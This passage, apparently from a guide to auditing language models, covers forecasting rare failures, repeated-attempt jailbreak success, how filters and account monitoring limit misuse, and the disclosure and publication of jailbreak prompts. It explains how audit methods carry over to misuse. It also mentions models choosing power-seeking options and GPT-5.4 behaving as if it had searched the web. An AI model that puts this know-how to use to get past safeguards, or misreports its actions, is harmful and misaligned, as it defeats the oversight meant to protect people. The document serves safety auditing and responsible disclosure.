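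A smaller experiment came closer to what an outside auditor can do. Jones and colleagues sent each prompt to Claude 3.5 Haiku 100 or 500 times and counted an answer as useful if it contained a specific keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted when some prompt would succeed more than half the time. An answer can contain the right keyword and still be wrong, so this measure overstates how much usable information the model gave.

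They also tested behaviour that nobody was trying to provoke. They wrote 100,000 system prompts for ordinary assistants, such as ones for sales or medicine, and asked multiple-choice questions in which one option would, for example, give the model more power. Their forecasts of the highest probability that the model would choose that option were off by 5 percentage points on average. The average error was 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no system prompt in the test had made the model choose that option more than half the time.

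All the models date from 2024, and Anthropic has since replaced them. The forecasts covered at most about 1,000 times as many prompts as the test, while a popular service handles billions of prompts. Nobody has shown that the linear trend used for the forecasts holds at that scale.

The method also assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same source. This assumption may be reasonable for everyday use if the developer samples test prompts from recent conversations. It is much less reasonable for deliberate misuse, because someone who gets a refusal will try different prompts that the test did not include.

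### Later tests with repeats and real conversations

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured harmful answers in general instead of the probability of one chosen sentence. They sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Llama 3.1 8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 repeats with random sampling, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. The figure for Phi-4 rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

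Grading errors may account for part of this rise. A second model judged the answers, and if it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of prompts would get at least one false alarm in 10,000 repeats. Such a low error rate would barely change the average failure rate, but it could account for most of the prompts counted as failing at least once. Anyone who repeats this test should have people check the flagged answers, especially for prompts with only one or two flags.

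Angell and colleagues also found that ordinary rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a low rate for one wording is poor evidence about another. Forecasts from many wordings did better. Using 30% of 7,725 reworded requests, the researchers closely predicted the worst cases in the other 70%. But they split the requests at random, so versions of the same request could appear in both groups, and the group they predicted was only about twice as large as the one they used. Predicting the worst cases among new kinds of request would be harder.

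Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) addressed the source of the prompts more directly in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took the opening parts of real ChatGPT conversations, had a new model write the next reply, and used the rate of misbehaviour as a forecast. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

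The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. The least accurate forecast for GPT-5.4 was of how often the model would use its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the true rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between their test environment and the real product. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the method was not clearly more accurate than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It was more useful when a rate changed by at least half, correctly predicting the direction of the change 84% of the time.

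Even this much data is unlikely to reveal the rarest failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a one-in-ten chance of appearing in a sample of one million. The conversations are also private. When the researchers instead used WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is still accurate enough for an outside auditor who wants a rough estimate.

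### Measuring rare failures with fewer calls

Kim and colleagues reduced the number of calls by sampling likely failures more often and then correcting for it. They used school maths problems with changeable names and numbers, which gave about 100,000 versions of each problem. If $P$ is the probability of a version in the original mixture and $Q$ is its probability in the new one, each failure counts with a weight of $P/Q$:

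$$\text{estimated rate} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i \, \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

Here $f_i$ is 1 if the model fails on call $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose one number appears in 1% of the problems and makes the model fail on 10% of them, and the model never fails on the other problems. The true failure rate is 0.1%, so 1,000 ordinary calls would produce about one failure. If the auditor puts that number in half of the problems, 1,000 calls produce about 50 failures. Each failure has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the estimate is 50 × 0.02/1,000 = 0.1%, which matches the true rate. In the best case, this approach needed 1/156 as many calls as ordinary sampling for the same precision.

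In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) divided the rare event into steps that are each common enough to measure. In an invented example, one answer in ten is longer than 1,000 words, one in ten of those is longer than 2,000, and one in ten of those is longer than 4,000, so the probability of an answer above 4,000 words is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%. They used this method to study excessively long answers from models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 calls.

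A failure rate always depends on the set of prompts as well as the model. In that study, the researchers used a mathematical formula to generate the prompts, and the estimated probabilities changed substantially when they changed the formula. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the probabilities as a way to compare models under the same conditions, not to estimate how often users will see the problem.

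Other researchers are trying to combine these methods with forecasting. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests feeding precise estimates for individual prompts into Jones and colleagues' method. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applies the same method to AI agents and trains them so that a small test gives a better forecast of their worst cases.

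### The average and the maximum

An auditor usually wants an average or a difference between two averages. Someone who wants a prohibited answer needs only one success. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 variants of a request that a model should refuse. For 999 of them, the model gives the prohibited answer 0.1% of the time, and for the remaining one it does so 50% of the time. The average is

$$\frac{999 \times 0.001 + 1 \times 0.5}{1000} \approx 0.15\%$$

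A report that gives only this average makes the model look safe. But the developer's table of results identifies the one variant that works half the time. Five attempts with that variant have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 0.5% for any of the others. The developer needs the table to fix the fault, but a person with bad intentions could use it to avoid having to search for a variant that works.

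Real failures can be at least this concentrated. In one of Kim and colleagues' maths problems, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred when the fraction 2/7 appeared in the question. In other problems, a single value accounted for 86% of Qwen2.5-Math's failures and 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's. Failures were more evenly spread in some of the remaining problems. These were harmless arithmetic mistakes, but they show how much an average over many versions of a request can hide.

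An auditor who deliberately looks for failures must weight them by how common each prompt is, or the result no longer shows how often users will meet the problem. Eshra and colleagues make the same point about automated searches for the worst prompts, which find failures without estimating how likely they are. Someone misusing the method doesn't need that estimate and can skip the weighting.

### What carries over from an audit to misuse

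Four parts of the audit method are also useful for misuse. Variation produces more versions of a request than a person would think of. Automatic scoring sorts thousands of answers without anyone reading them. Ranking identifies the versions that worked best, and repetition makes at least one success more likely even when the chance on each attempt is small.

A misuser can skip most of the work that makes an audit convincing. They don't need matched pairs or a baseline, because it doesn't matter to them which detail changed the answer. They also don't need a representative set of prompts or a correction for multiple comparisons. A lucky result that would be a false alarm in an audit is still a success for them, as long as the answer is usable.

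How much an audit helps people misuse a model depends mainly on which tasks it tests. A bias audit of permitted tasks helps them very little. Knowing that a model invites one applicant slightly more often than another does not help anyone obtain a prohibited answer, since the model was willing to assess both applications. The same is true of the political essays and the rankings of countries.

Audits of refusals reveal more to a misuser. If the requests are harmless, such as ordinary coding tasks for an organisation that a government dislikes, the results mostly show where the model is too cautious, but they may also reveal which details affect whether it answers. Audits of requests that the model should refuse are the most sensitive, because any successful prompt in the results is a working example of the failure. A list of exact prompts with their success rates also helps a misuser much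 more than an overall refusal rate does.

Even the most sensitive list of prompts loses value over time, because the developer can fix the listed faults and a new version of the model may respond differently to every prompt. Open models are an exception, since people who have already downloaded one can keep using the old version.

### What limits repeated attempts

If nothing stops a person from trying again, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, $1 - (1-p)^n$, approaches 100% as attempts increase, for any $p$ above zero. Developers therefore combine several safeguards. The International AI Safety Report (2025) describes this as defence in depth, with protections in training, deployment and later monitoring. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026 before the release of GPT-6 Astra, lists refusals learned in training, classifiers that check for misuse while the system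 runs, and later detection and disruption of threats.

A filter reduces the chance of success on each attempt. Suppose a model gives a prohibited answer 1% of the time and a filter stops 95% of those answers. The chance that an attempt succeeds falls from 1% to 0.05%, and the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts falls from 63% to 5%. This assumes that the filter's mistakes are random. If the filter always misses the answers to one variant, it gives no protection against repeats of that variant. Developers should test filters on many variants as well as many repeats.

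Account monitoring limits the number of attempts. If each attempt has a chance $s$ of success and a separate chance $d$ of getting the account closed, the chance of a success before the account closes is

$$\frac{s}{s+d}$$

With $s$ = 0.05% and $d$ = 5%, this is about 1%. Without monitoring, 10,000 attempts with the same filter would have a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. The monitor can miss most attempts and still be effective, because a person who has to make thousands will probably trigger it early. The monitor is less effective against someone who already knows a variant that succeeds half the time, which is another reason a detailed list of results is sensitive.

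A person whose account is disabled can open another. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says that the company may disable an account, ban the same user's other accounts and try to stop the person from opening new ones. OpenAI uses automated systems to look for signs of harmful activity at scale, and its rules prohibit attempts to get around its safeguards. An honest auditor's tests of refusals can look much like such attempts to an automated system.

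Restricted access keeps most people from making any attempt. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company strengthened its protections for Astra because it is OpenAI's first model to reach the level it calls Critical for cybersecurity. Notebookcheck reported before the release that only a small group of testers would get the advanced cybersecurity features at first. It also reported that when a safeguard flags an action in ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, the user has to review the action before the model continues, while a flagged task sent through the developer interface stops. An automated series of attempts would therefore lose any flagged task.

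Notebookcheck also gives OpenAI's own figures for known attempts to get past the safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but it is an average. The 8.5% that Astra did not refuse could be spread thinly across all the known attempts, or it could come from a few that work nearly every time. The second case would be much worse, but the average would be the same. The figure also doesn't cover attempts that nobody has recorded yet.

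Outside tests point to a similar mix of progress and weakness. The British AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that for some kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to defeat the safeguards of one model as those of another released six months earlier. Computer Weekly reported that the time the institute's testers took to find a general way past a model's safeguards rose from minutes to several hours. But the testers found some weakness in every system they tested, according to the British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The need for several hours of expert work will deter a casual misuser, but not a determined group with money and skilled staff. These tests also predate Astra.

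Filters, account checks and restricted access depend on a company that runs the model. Someone who downloads an open model can run it without these safeguards and repeat a prompt as often as their computer allows. Angell and colleagues measured refusals by open models, so their results do not show how often a person could succeed against a commercial service that combines several safeguards.

A misuser also has to know whether an answer is correct. An auditor can prepare questions with known answers or pay experts to grade a sample. A person who lacks the knowledge to judge an answer may end up with many confident but conflicting ones and no safe way to choose between them. Taking the most common answer does not solve this, because a model can make the same mistake every time. Kim and colleagues let each model answer a problem up to 24 times and took the majority answer, which removed many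 random errors but left the systematic ones. This obstacle is weaker when anyone can check the result, for example by reading a threatening message or running a piece of code.

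## Access, disclosure and the publication of prompts

Account checks that slow down people who misuse a model can also stop an honest auditor. Before sending any prompts, anyone who plans to test refusals should find out what the developer permits and decide what to do with any harmful answers.

### Choosing how to reach the model

Many people use a model through a consumer app, which adds the company's system prompt, its filters and sometimes a memory of the user. To learn what those people see, an auditor has to test the app, as the Princeton researchers did with real ChatGPT accounts. The developer interface is better for running large sets of prompts because the auditor can write the system prompt and automate the calls. However, its results may not apply to the app, as Convovo's election test showed.

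With open weights, an auditor can test a fixed version of the model and read token probabilities directly, without an account that a company can close. However, open weights lack the filters that a company runs around its own service. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, report from their own experience that most outside safety testing focused on OpenAI's models and Meta's Llama. Researchers liked Llama partly because they could run it on their own computers without risking a suspension. Access rules therefore influence which models get tested.

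An outsider testing a hosted model also finds it hard to tell where a refusal came from. Longpre and colleagues point out that a filter may have caught the request, the model may have declined, or the app may have cut off the answer. The auditor should record error messages and truncated answers separately from refusals that the model wrote.

### What the usage terms allow

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force from 20 November 2026, prohibit "unsolicited safety testing" and circumventing the company's safeguards, but permit "model evaluation and benchmarking" within certain limits. The policies don't define the boundary between evaluation and safety testing. A name-swap battery is probably evaluation, because the model normally completes every task in it. A battery of requests that the model should refuse looks much more like safety testing, so the auditor should ask OpenAI first. The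 company grants some partners exceptions case by case.

OpenAI prohibits anyone from using its models' outputs to train a rival model, or supplying them for that purpose, even if the outputs come from an evaluation. An auditor who plans to release thousands of ChatGPT answers should check how this rule applies to a public dataset.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits deliberately bypassing a model's guardrails without prior authorization, including by instructing the model to produce harmful outputs. The rule covers the request itself, so an auditor needs permission even if they delete every answer. Anthropic lets some users apply for adjusted safeguards, for example in cybersecurity and the life sciences, but an auditor with adjusted safeguards would be measuring a different product from the one the public uses.

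Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) prohibits circumventing safety filters but allows exceptions on scientific or educational grounds, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. Google's *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* presents these exceptions as an addition to the rules. The policy gives no procedure for requesting an exception, so a researcher who relies on one may learn only afterwards whether Google agrees.

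Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as they stood in November 2025. All five companies prohibited abuse of their platforms, and the terms often counted breaching guardrails as abuse. The researchers conclude that the terms would rule out independent tests of guardrails, even though such tests are important. They also found no direct link for requesting the approval that OpenAI required for national security work.

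Davidson and colleagues propose a standard "Research Use" addendum that would expressly permit genuine research under ethical oversight. They studied documents and did not interview researchers, so their comparison shows what companies prohibit but not how often companies enforce those prohibitions.

### When monitoring stops an audit

In October 2026, a security researcher known as log4j said that OpenAI had banned his account for "cyber abuse" after he used its coding tool Codex to study the software in Samsung televisions. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* reports that Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, called such blocks largely accidental and said that Codex does not prohibit reverse engineering. OpenAI apologised and restored the account after 11 days, according to 凤凰网's Chinese report *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听*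 (2026).

The researcher was not running a prompt audit, but an 11-day interruption could ruin one, because the provider might update the model before the audit resumes. Sending the prompt versions in random order limits the damage, because the auditor can still compare the answers collected before the ban.

Tom's Guide reported in *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* that Anthropic cut off several life-science researchers in 2026 without knowing whether they meant harm. One reportedly wanted help with a grant proposal to modify the chikungunya virus, which can be legitimate science. Anthropic acted because the researchers were doing sensitive work while trying to hide their location and purpose. An auditor may have good reason to hide a bias test's purpose from the model, but hiding a refusal test from the company invites the same suspicion.

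A small risk of losing the account on each request adds up over a large set of prompts. If each request that the model should refuse has a 5% chance of getting the account closed, an honest auditor's chance of finishing 100 such requests is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. If one prompt variant triggers the monitor more often than another, the auditor also loses more answers from that variant, which can distort the comparison.

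Most of the closed accounts may belong to honest people. Suppose 1,000 researchers and 100 misusers send such requests, and the monitor closes half of the researchers' accounts and 90% of the misusers'. Of the 590 closed accounts, 500 belong to researchers. A less sensitive monitor would close fewer researchers' accounts but miss more misusers. To reduce both errors, the company needs information that the prompts don't contain, such as advance notice from the auditor.

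OpenAI and Google both let users appeal. According to Google's support page on its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, repeated violations may lead to restrictions on a person's whole Google account, which could include their email. Auditors should therefore save results outside the account as they work.

### Safe harbours and the law

Longpre and colleagues propose that AI companies make two promises to researchers who act in good faith and follow published rules. Under a legal safe harbour, the company would not sue them. Under a technical safe harbour, it would make all reasonable efforts not to suspend their accounts, and would reinstate any that it had wrongly penalised. Longpre's team knows of suspensions by OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, but withholds most details to protect the people involved. In one public case, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had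 found that its image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem".

One objection is that misusers would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer that protection would depend on conduct, which a researcher would have to justify afterwards. They also don't want companies to be the only judges of who acted in good faith. Judging conduct afterwards works well for lawsuits, but an account monitor has to decide while the requests are still arriving. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggest that universities or nonprofits vet people in advance and take responsibility for any misuse through their access keys. They acknowledge that the system would fail if companies accepted only a few partners.

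OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading an early draft of the proposal, but Longpre and colleagues found the scope ambiguous. OpenAI currently prohibits unsolicited safety testing, so an auditor should ask OpenAI before relying on that protection. A company's promise also provides no defence against criminal charges, and in some countries generating certain images can be illegal even as a test.

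American researchers also worried about Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits people from circumventing technical controls on access to copyrighted works. A filter on a model might count as such a control. In a letter to the Copyright Office, the Hacking Policy Council (2024) argued that the lack of clear legal protection was likely to deter honest research.

The U.S. Copyright Office considered an exemption for research on generative AI in its *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) and refused it that October. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, the head of the Office, Shira Perlmutter, reasoned that the harms researchers described came from companies' control over their platforms, not from Section 1201. Another federal agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, had supported an exemption.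 An official quoted in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) stressed that the refusal was not a judgement on the underlying policy.

The Office did clarify that common AI research techniques alone do not violate Section 1201. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office* describes this as good news. Casey Ellis of the security company Bugcrowd, quoted in Alger (2024), *US Copyright Office states common AI research does not violate DMCA*, also welcomed it. But the clarification applies only to Section 1201. A company can still close a researcher's account, and it might sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorized access to computers.

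*Who Can Say No?* (2026) recounts that Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September 2026 to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. Evaluators with this access could investigate the causes of a gap as well as its size. The pledges do not extend to auditors whom neither company has chosen.

### Measuring refusals without collecting the answers

An auditor can calculate a refusal rate without obtaining any prohibited information. The safest way is to use harmless requests that differ in some sensitive detail, such as CrowdStrike's coding tasks for Falun Gong. If the audit has to include requests that the model should refuse, and the developer has agreed, the auditor can limit each answer to its first few dozen tokens, which are usually enough to show whether the model has started to comply.

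Grading only the start of an answer causes some errors, because a model may begin helpfully and then decline, as DeepSeek-R1 often did, or open with a warning and then do what the user asked. The auditor can estimate the error rate on harmless requests by comparing grades for the first few dozen tokens with grades for the full answers. With open weights, the auditor can also calculate the probability of a particular refusal sentence without generating an answer, as Jones and colleagues did for prohibited sentences.

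The auditor also needs a rule for stopping. In the rules that Longpre and colleagues set out, a researcher who comes across someone else's confidential data has to stop testing, report it immediately and delete all copies. The auditor can adopt a similar rule for dangerous answers, but stopping early affects the statistics. Suppose that the auditor repeats one prompt until the first failure, which comes on call $N$, and estimates the failure rate as $1/N$. If the true rate is $p$ = 1%, the estimate averages

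$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{n}\, p(1-p)^{n-1} = \frac{-p \ln p}{1-p} \approx 4.7\%$$

which is nearly five times too high. Stopping at the second failure and using $1/(N-1)$ gives the right answer on average. But the standard deviation of that estimate is about 1.9 percentage points, almost twice the rate itself. A precise figure for this prompt would require many more harmful answers, and it is rarely worth collecting them, because one confirmed failure is enough for the developer to start investigating.

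An auditor who keeps any harmful answers should store them in an encrypted file, separate from the prompts, with a short list of people who can open it and a date for deletion. If the auditor deletes every answer immediately, nobody can check the grader, so a small sample can stay until two people have reviewed it. After that, the auditor needs only the verdicts. If another company's model grades the answers, that company also receives the harmful text, and its terms apply too.

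### Telling the developer

Bias findings are fairly easy to report. Anthropic, for example, provides an email address for reporting biased outputs. The auditor does not need to keep the finding secret while the developer works on it, though showing the developer a draft may reveal mistakes in the audit's set-up.

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (August 2026), Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safeguards, are hard to report, and that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer any concrete way to do so. Barton-Cooper is a research manager at the AI safety organisation MATS, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers and governments. For weapons-related findings, both companies require researchers to join a programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even faults that it has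 already fixed.

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security faults. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a method that worked across many kinds of harmful request. His evidence included redacted instructions for a chemical weapon, but he received only an automated reply.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to make several changes immediately. Non-disclosure agreements should still cover full prompts and harmful answers, but researchers should be free to describe a finding in general terms once the developer has fixed it or a reasonable period has passed. Researchers should also be free to warn governments and any other company whose models have the same fault. Developers should publish their criteria for judging how serious a jailbreak is, accept reports all year, and share data about jailbreaks with each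 other.

As a longer-term measure, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house. A researcher would submit a finding once, and specialists would grade it by a common standard. The clearing house would then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and set a deadline for fixes. After that, the researcher could publish and receive credit and a payment. The clearing house would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had and how long the fixes took.

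This is modelled on the CERT Coordination Center, which has coordinated the repair and disclosure of software faults since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models into the centre's existing process. The tool depends on developers choosing to take part.

The comparison with software is imperfect because a software company can usually patch a specific line of code, whereas Google has argued that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. Longpre and colleagues give the usual confidentiality period in security research as 90 days. If Google is right about even some cases, a fixed deadline could expire before a repair exists. A central collection of working jailbreaks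 would also be an attractive target for thieves. Neither problem justifies ignoring reports, and Anthropic's channel for cybersecurity jailbreaks shows that a more open system can work. Anyone can use it without a non-disclosure agreement, publish at a time coordinated with Anthropic, and alert other affected companies.

### The dispute over publishing prompts

Other researchers can't properly check an audit without its prompts. Readers of CrowdStrike's audit, for instance, have to guess how its phrases combine into 121 settings. Longpre and colleagues warn that excessive caution makes research less reproducible and delays public knowledge of the most sensitive findings. Publishing prompts also puts pressure on developers, which matters when a private report gets only an automated reply. But auditors can create much of that pressure by announcing the kind of fault and when they reported it,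 without releasing a working prompt.

Miessler (2025), in *Thoughts on Prompt Injection OPSEC*, defends openness in a related field. Prompt injection means placing instructions in text a model will read, such as a web page, so that the model follows them instead of its user's. Miessler was replying to a post in which Disesdi Susanna Cox criticised security testers for publishing their prompts. Cox argued that these weaknesses have no complete fix, and that blocking even 50,000 prompts leaves almost endless variations. An attacker can therefore keep changing a published prompt until it works.

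Miessler answers that defenders who understand an attack can still reduce the risk, and that a reduction of 50% to 90% is worth having. He adds that capable attackers have known for years how to automate the search, so they learn little from publication. His evidence that openness favours defenders is weak, because it comes from an analysis by his own AI system and he calls the results mixed.

The claim about capable attackers is plausible, but it doesn't address less capable ones. Publishing a general way past a model's safeguards would save another expert the hours that British government testers needed to find one, and it would give novices a method they might never have found themselves. Such readers probably exist. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to get past AI safeguards.

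The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Miessler says that he and his colleagues keep any prompt that worked against a real customer out of their public collections and share at most the general technique. The remaining dispute depends largely on whether the developer can repair the fault. Publishing the prompts after a repair does little damage and lets others check the work. If the developer can't repair the fault, waiting 90 days only postpones the harm, and the auditor should withhold the working prompts for as long as the fault remains.

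Published prompts can also become less useful as tests, because a developer can train a model to refuse those particular prompts without making it safer in general. A similar effect can occur by accident if the prompts end up in the model's training data. Shared collections do save work and make results comparable. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 people who build or evaluate collections of adversarial prompts, some of whom repurpose existing collections instead of starting from scratch. Widely used collections include AdvBench, with 500 prompts, and HarmBench, with about 2,400 test cases.

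### What to release in three cases

An auditor can release everything, publish only the method and totals, or give the prompts to people who ask and qualify.

| Battery | Full release | Method and totals only | Access on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name swap | Best choice for most prompts | Prevents readers from finding design errors | Useful for wordings saved for later audits |
| Refusal consistency | Suitable if every request is harmless | Best public version if the model should refuse the requests | Lets other researchers check the result |
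| Ranked list of successful variants | Gives imitators working prompts | Best public version | Only for affected developers and a trusted checker |

An auditor can usually publish a set of name-swap prompts in full, as Rozado did, and readers may then spot a pair that differs in more than the name. The auditor should still keep some wordings unpublished for later use and remove personal details if any of the applications are real.

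For a refusal-consistency battery, the auditor should separate harmless requests from those the model should refuse. The report on the second group can give the number of prompts, the overall refusal rate, its standard error and the grader's error rates. Even a breakdown by factor can be sensitive. If refusals fall from 95% to 40% at one level of a factor, a misuser can learn where to start from a table that names the level. The auditor should give that table to the developer immediately but publish it only after a repair.

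When an audit produces a ranked list of successful variants, the auditors can give the developer the exact prompts and report publicly only that, for example, one variant in 1,000 succeeded in half of its attempts. Readers then know how serious the fault is without seeing a description of the variant.

To let others verify a secret list of prompts, the auditor can publish its hash on the day the audit ends. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing one character in the file produces a different code. A checker who later receives the list can recompute the hash to confirm that nobody has altered the list. The checker can then rerun a sample of the prompts, with the developer's permission, and publish only whether the totals hold.

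Access on request becomes less safe as more people receive the file. If each of 50 recipients has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or about 40%. Longpre and colleagues found that researchers with personal connections to a company seemed to get into its access programmes more easily, so a university or a clearing house would choose recipients more fairly than the developer. The auditor can relax the restrictions once the developer has repaired the fault and withdrawn the old version, which may never happen with an open model.
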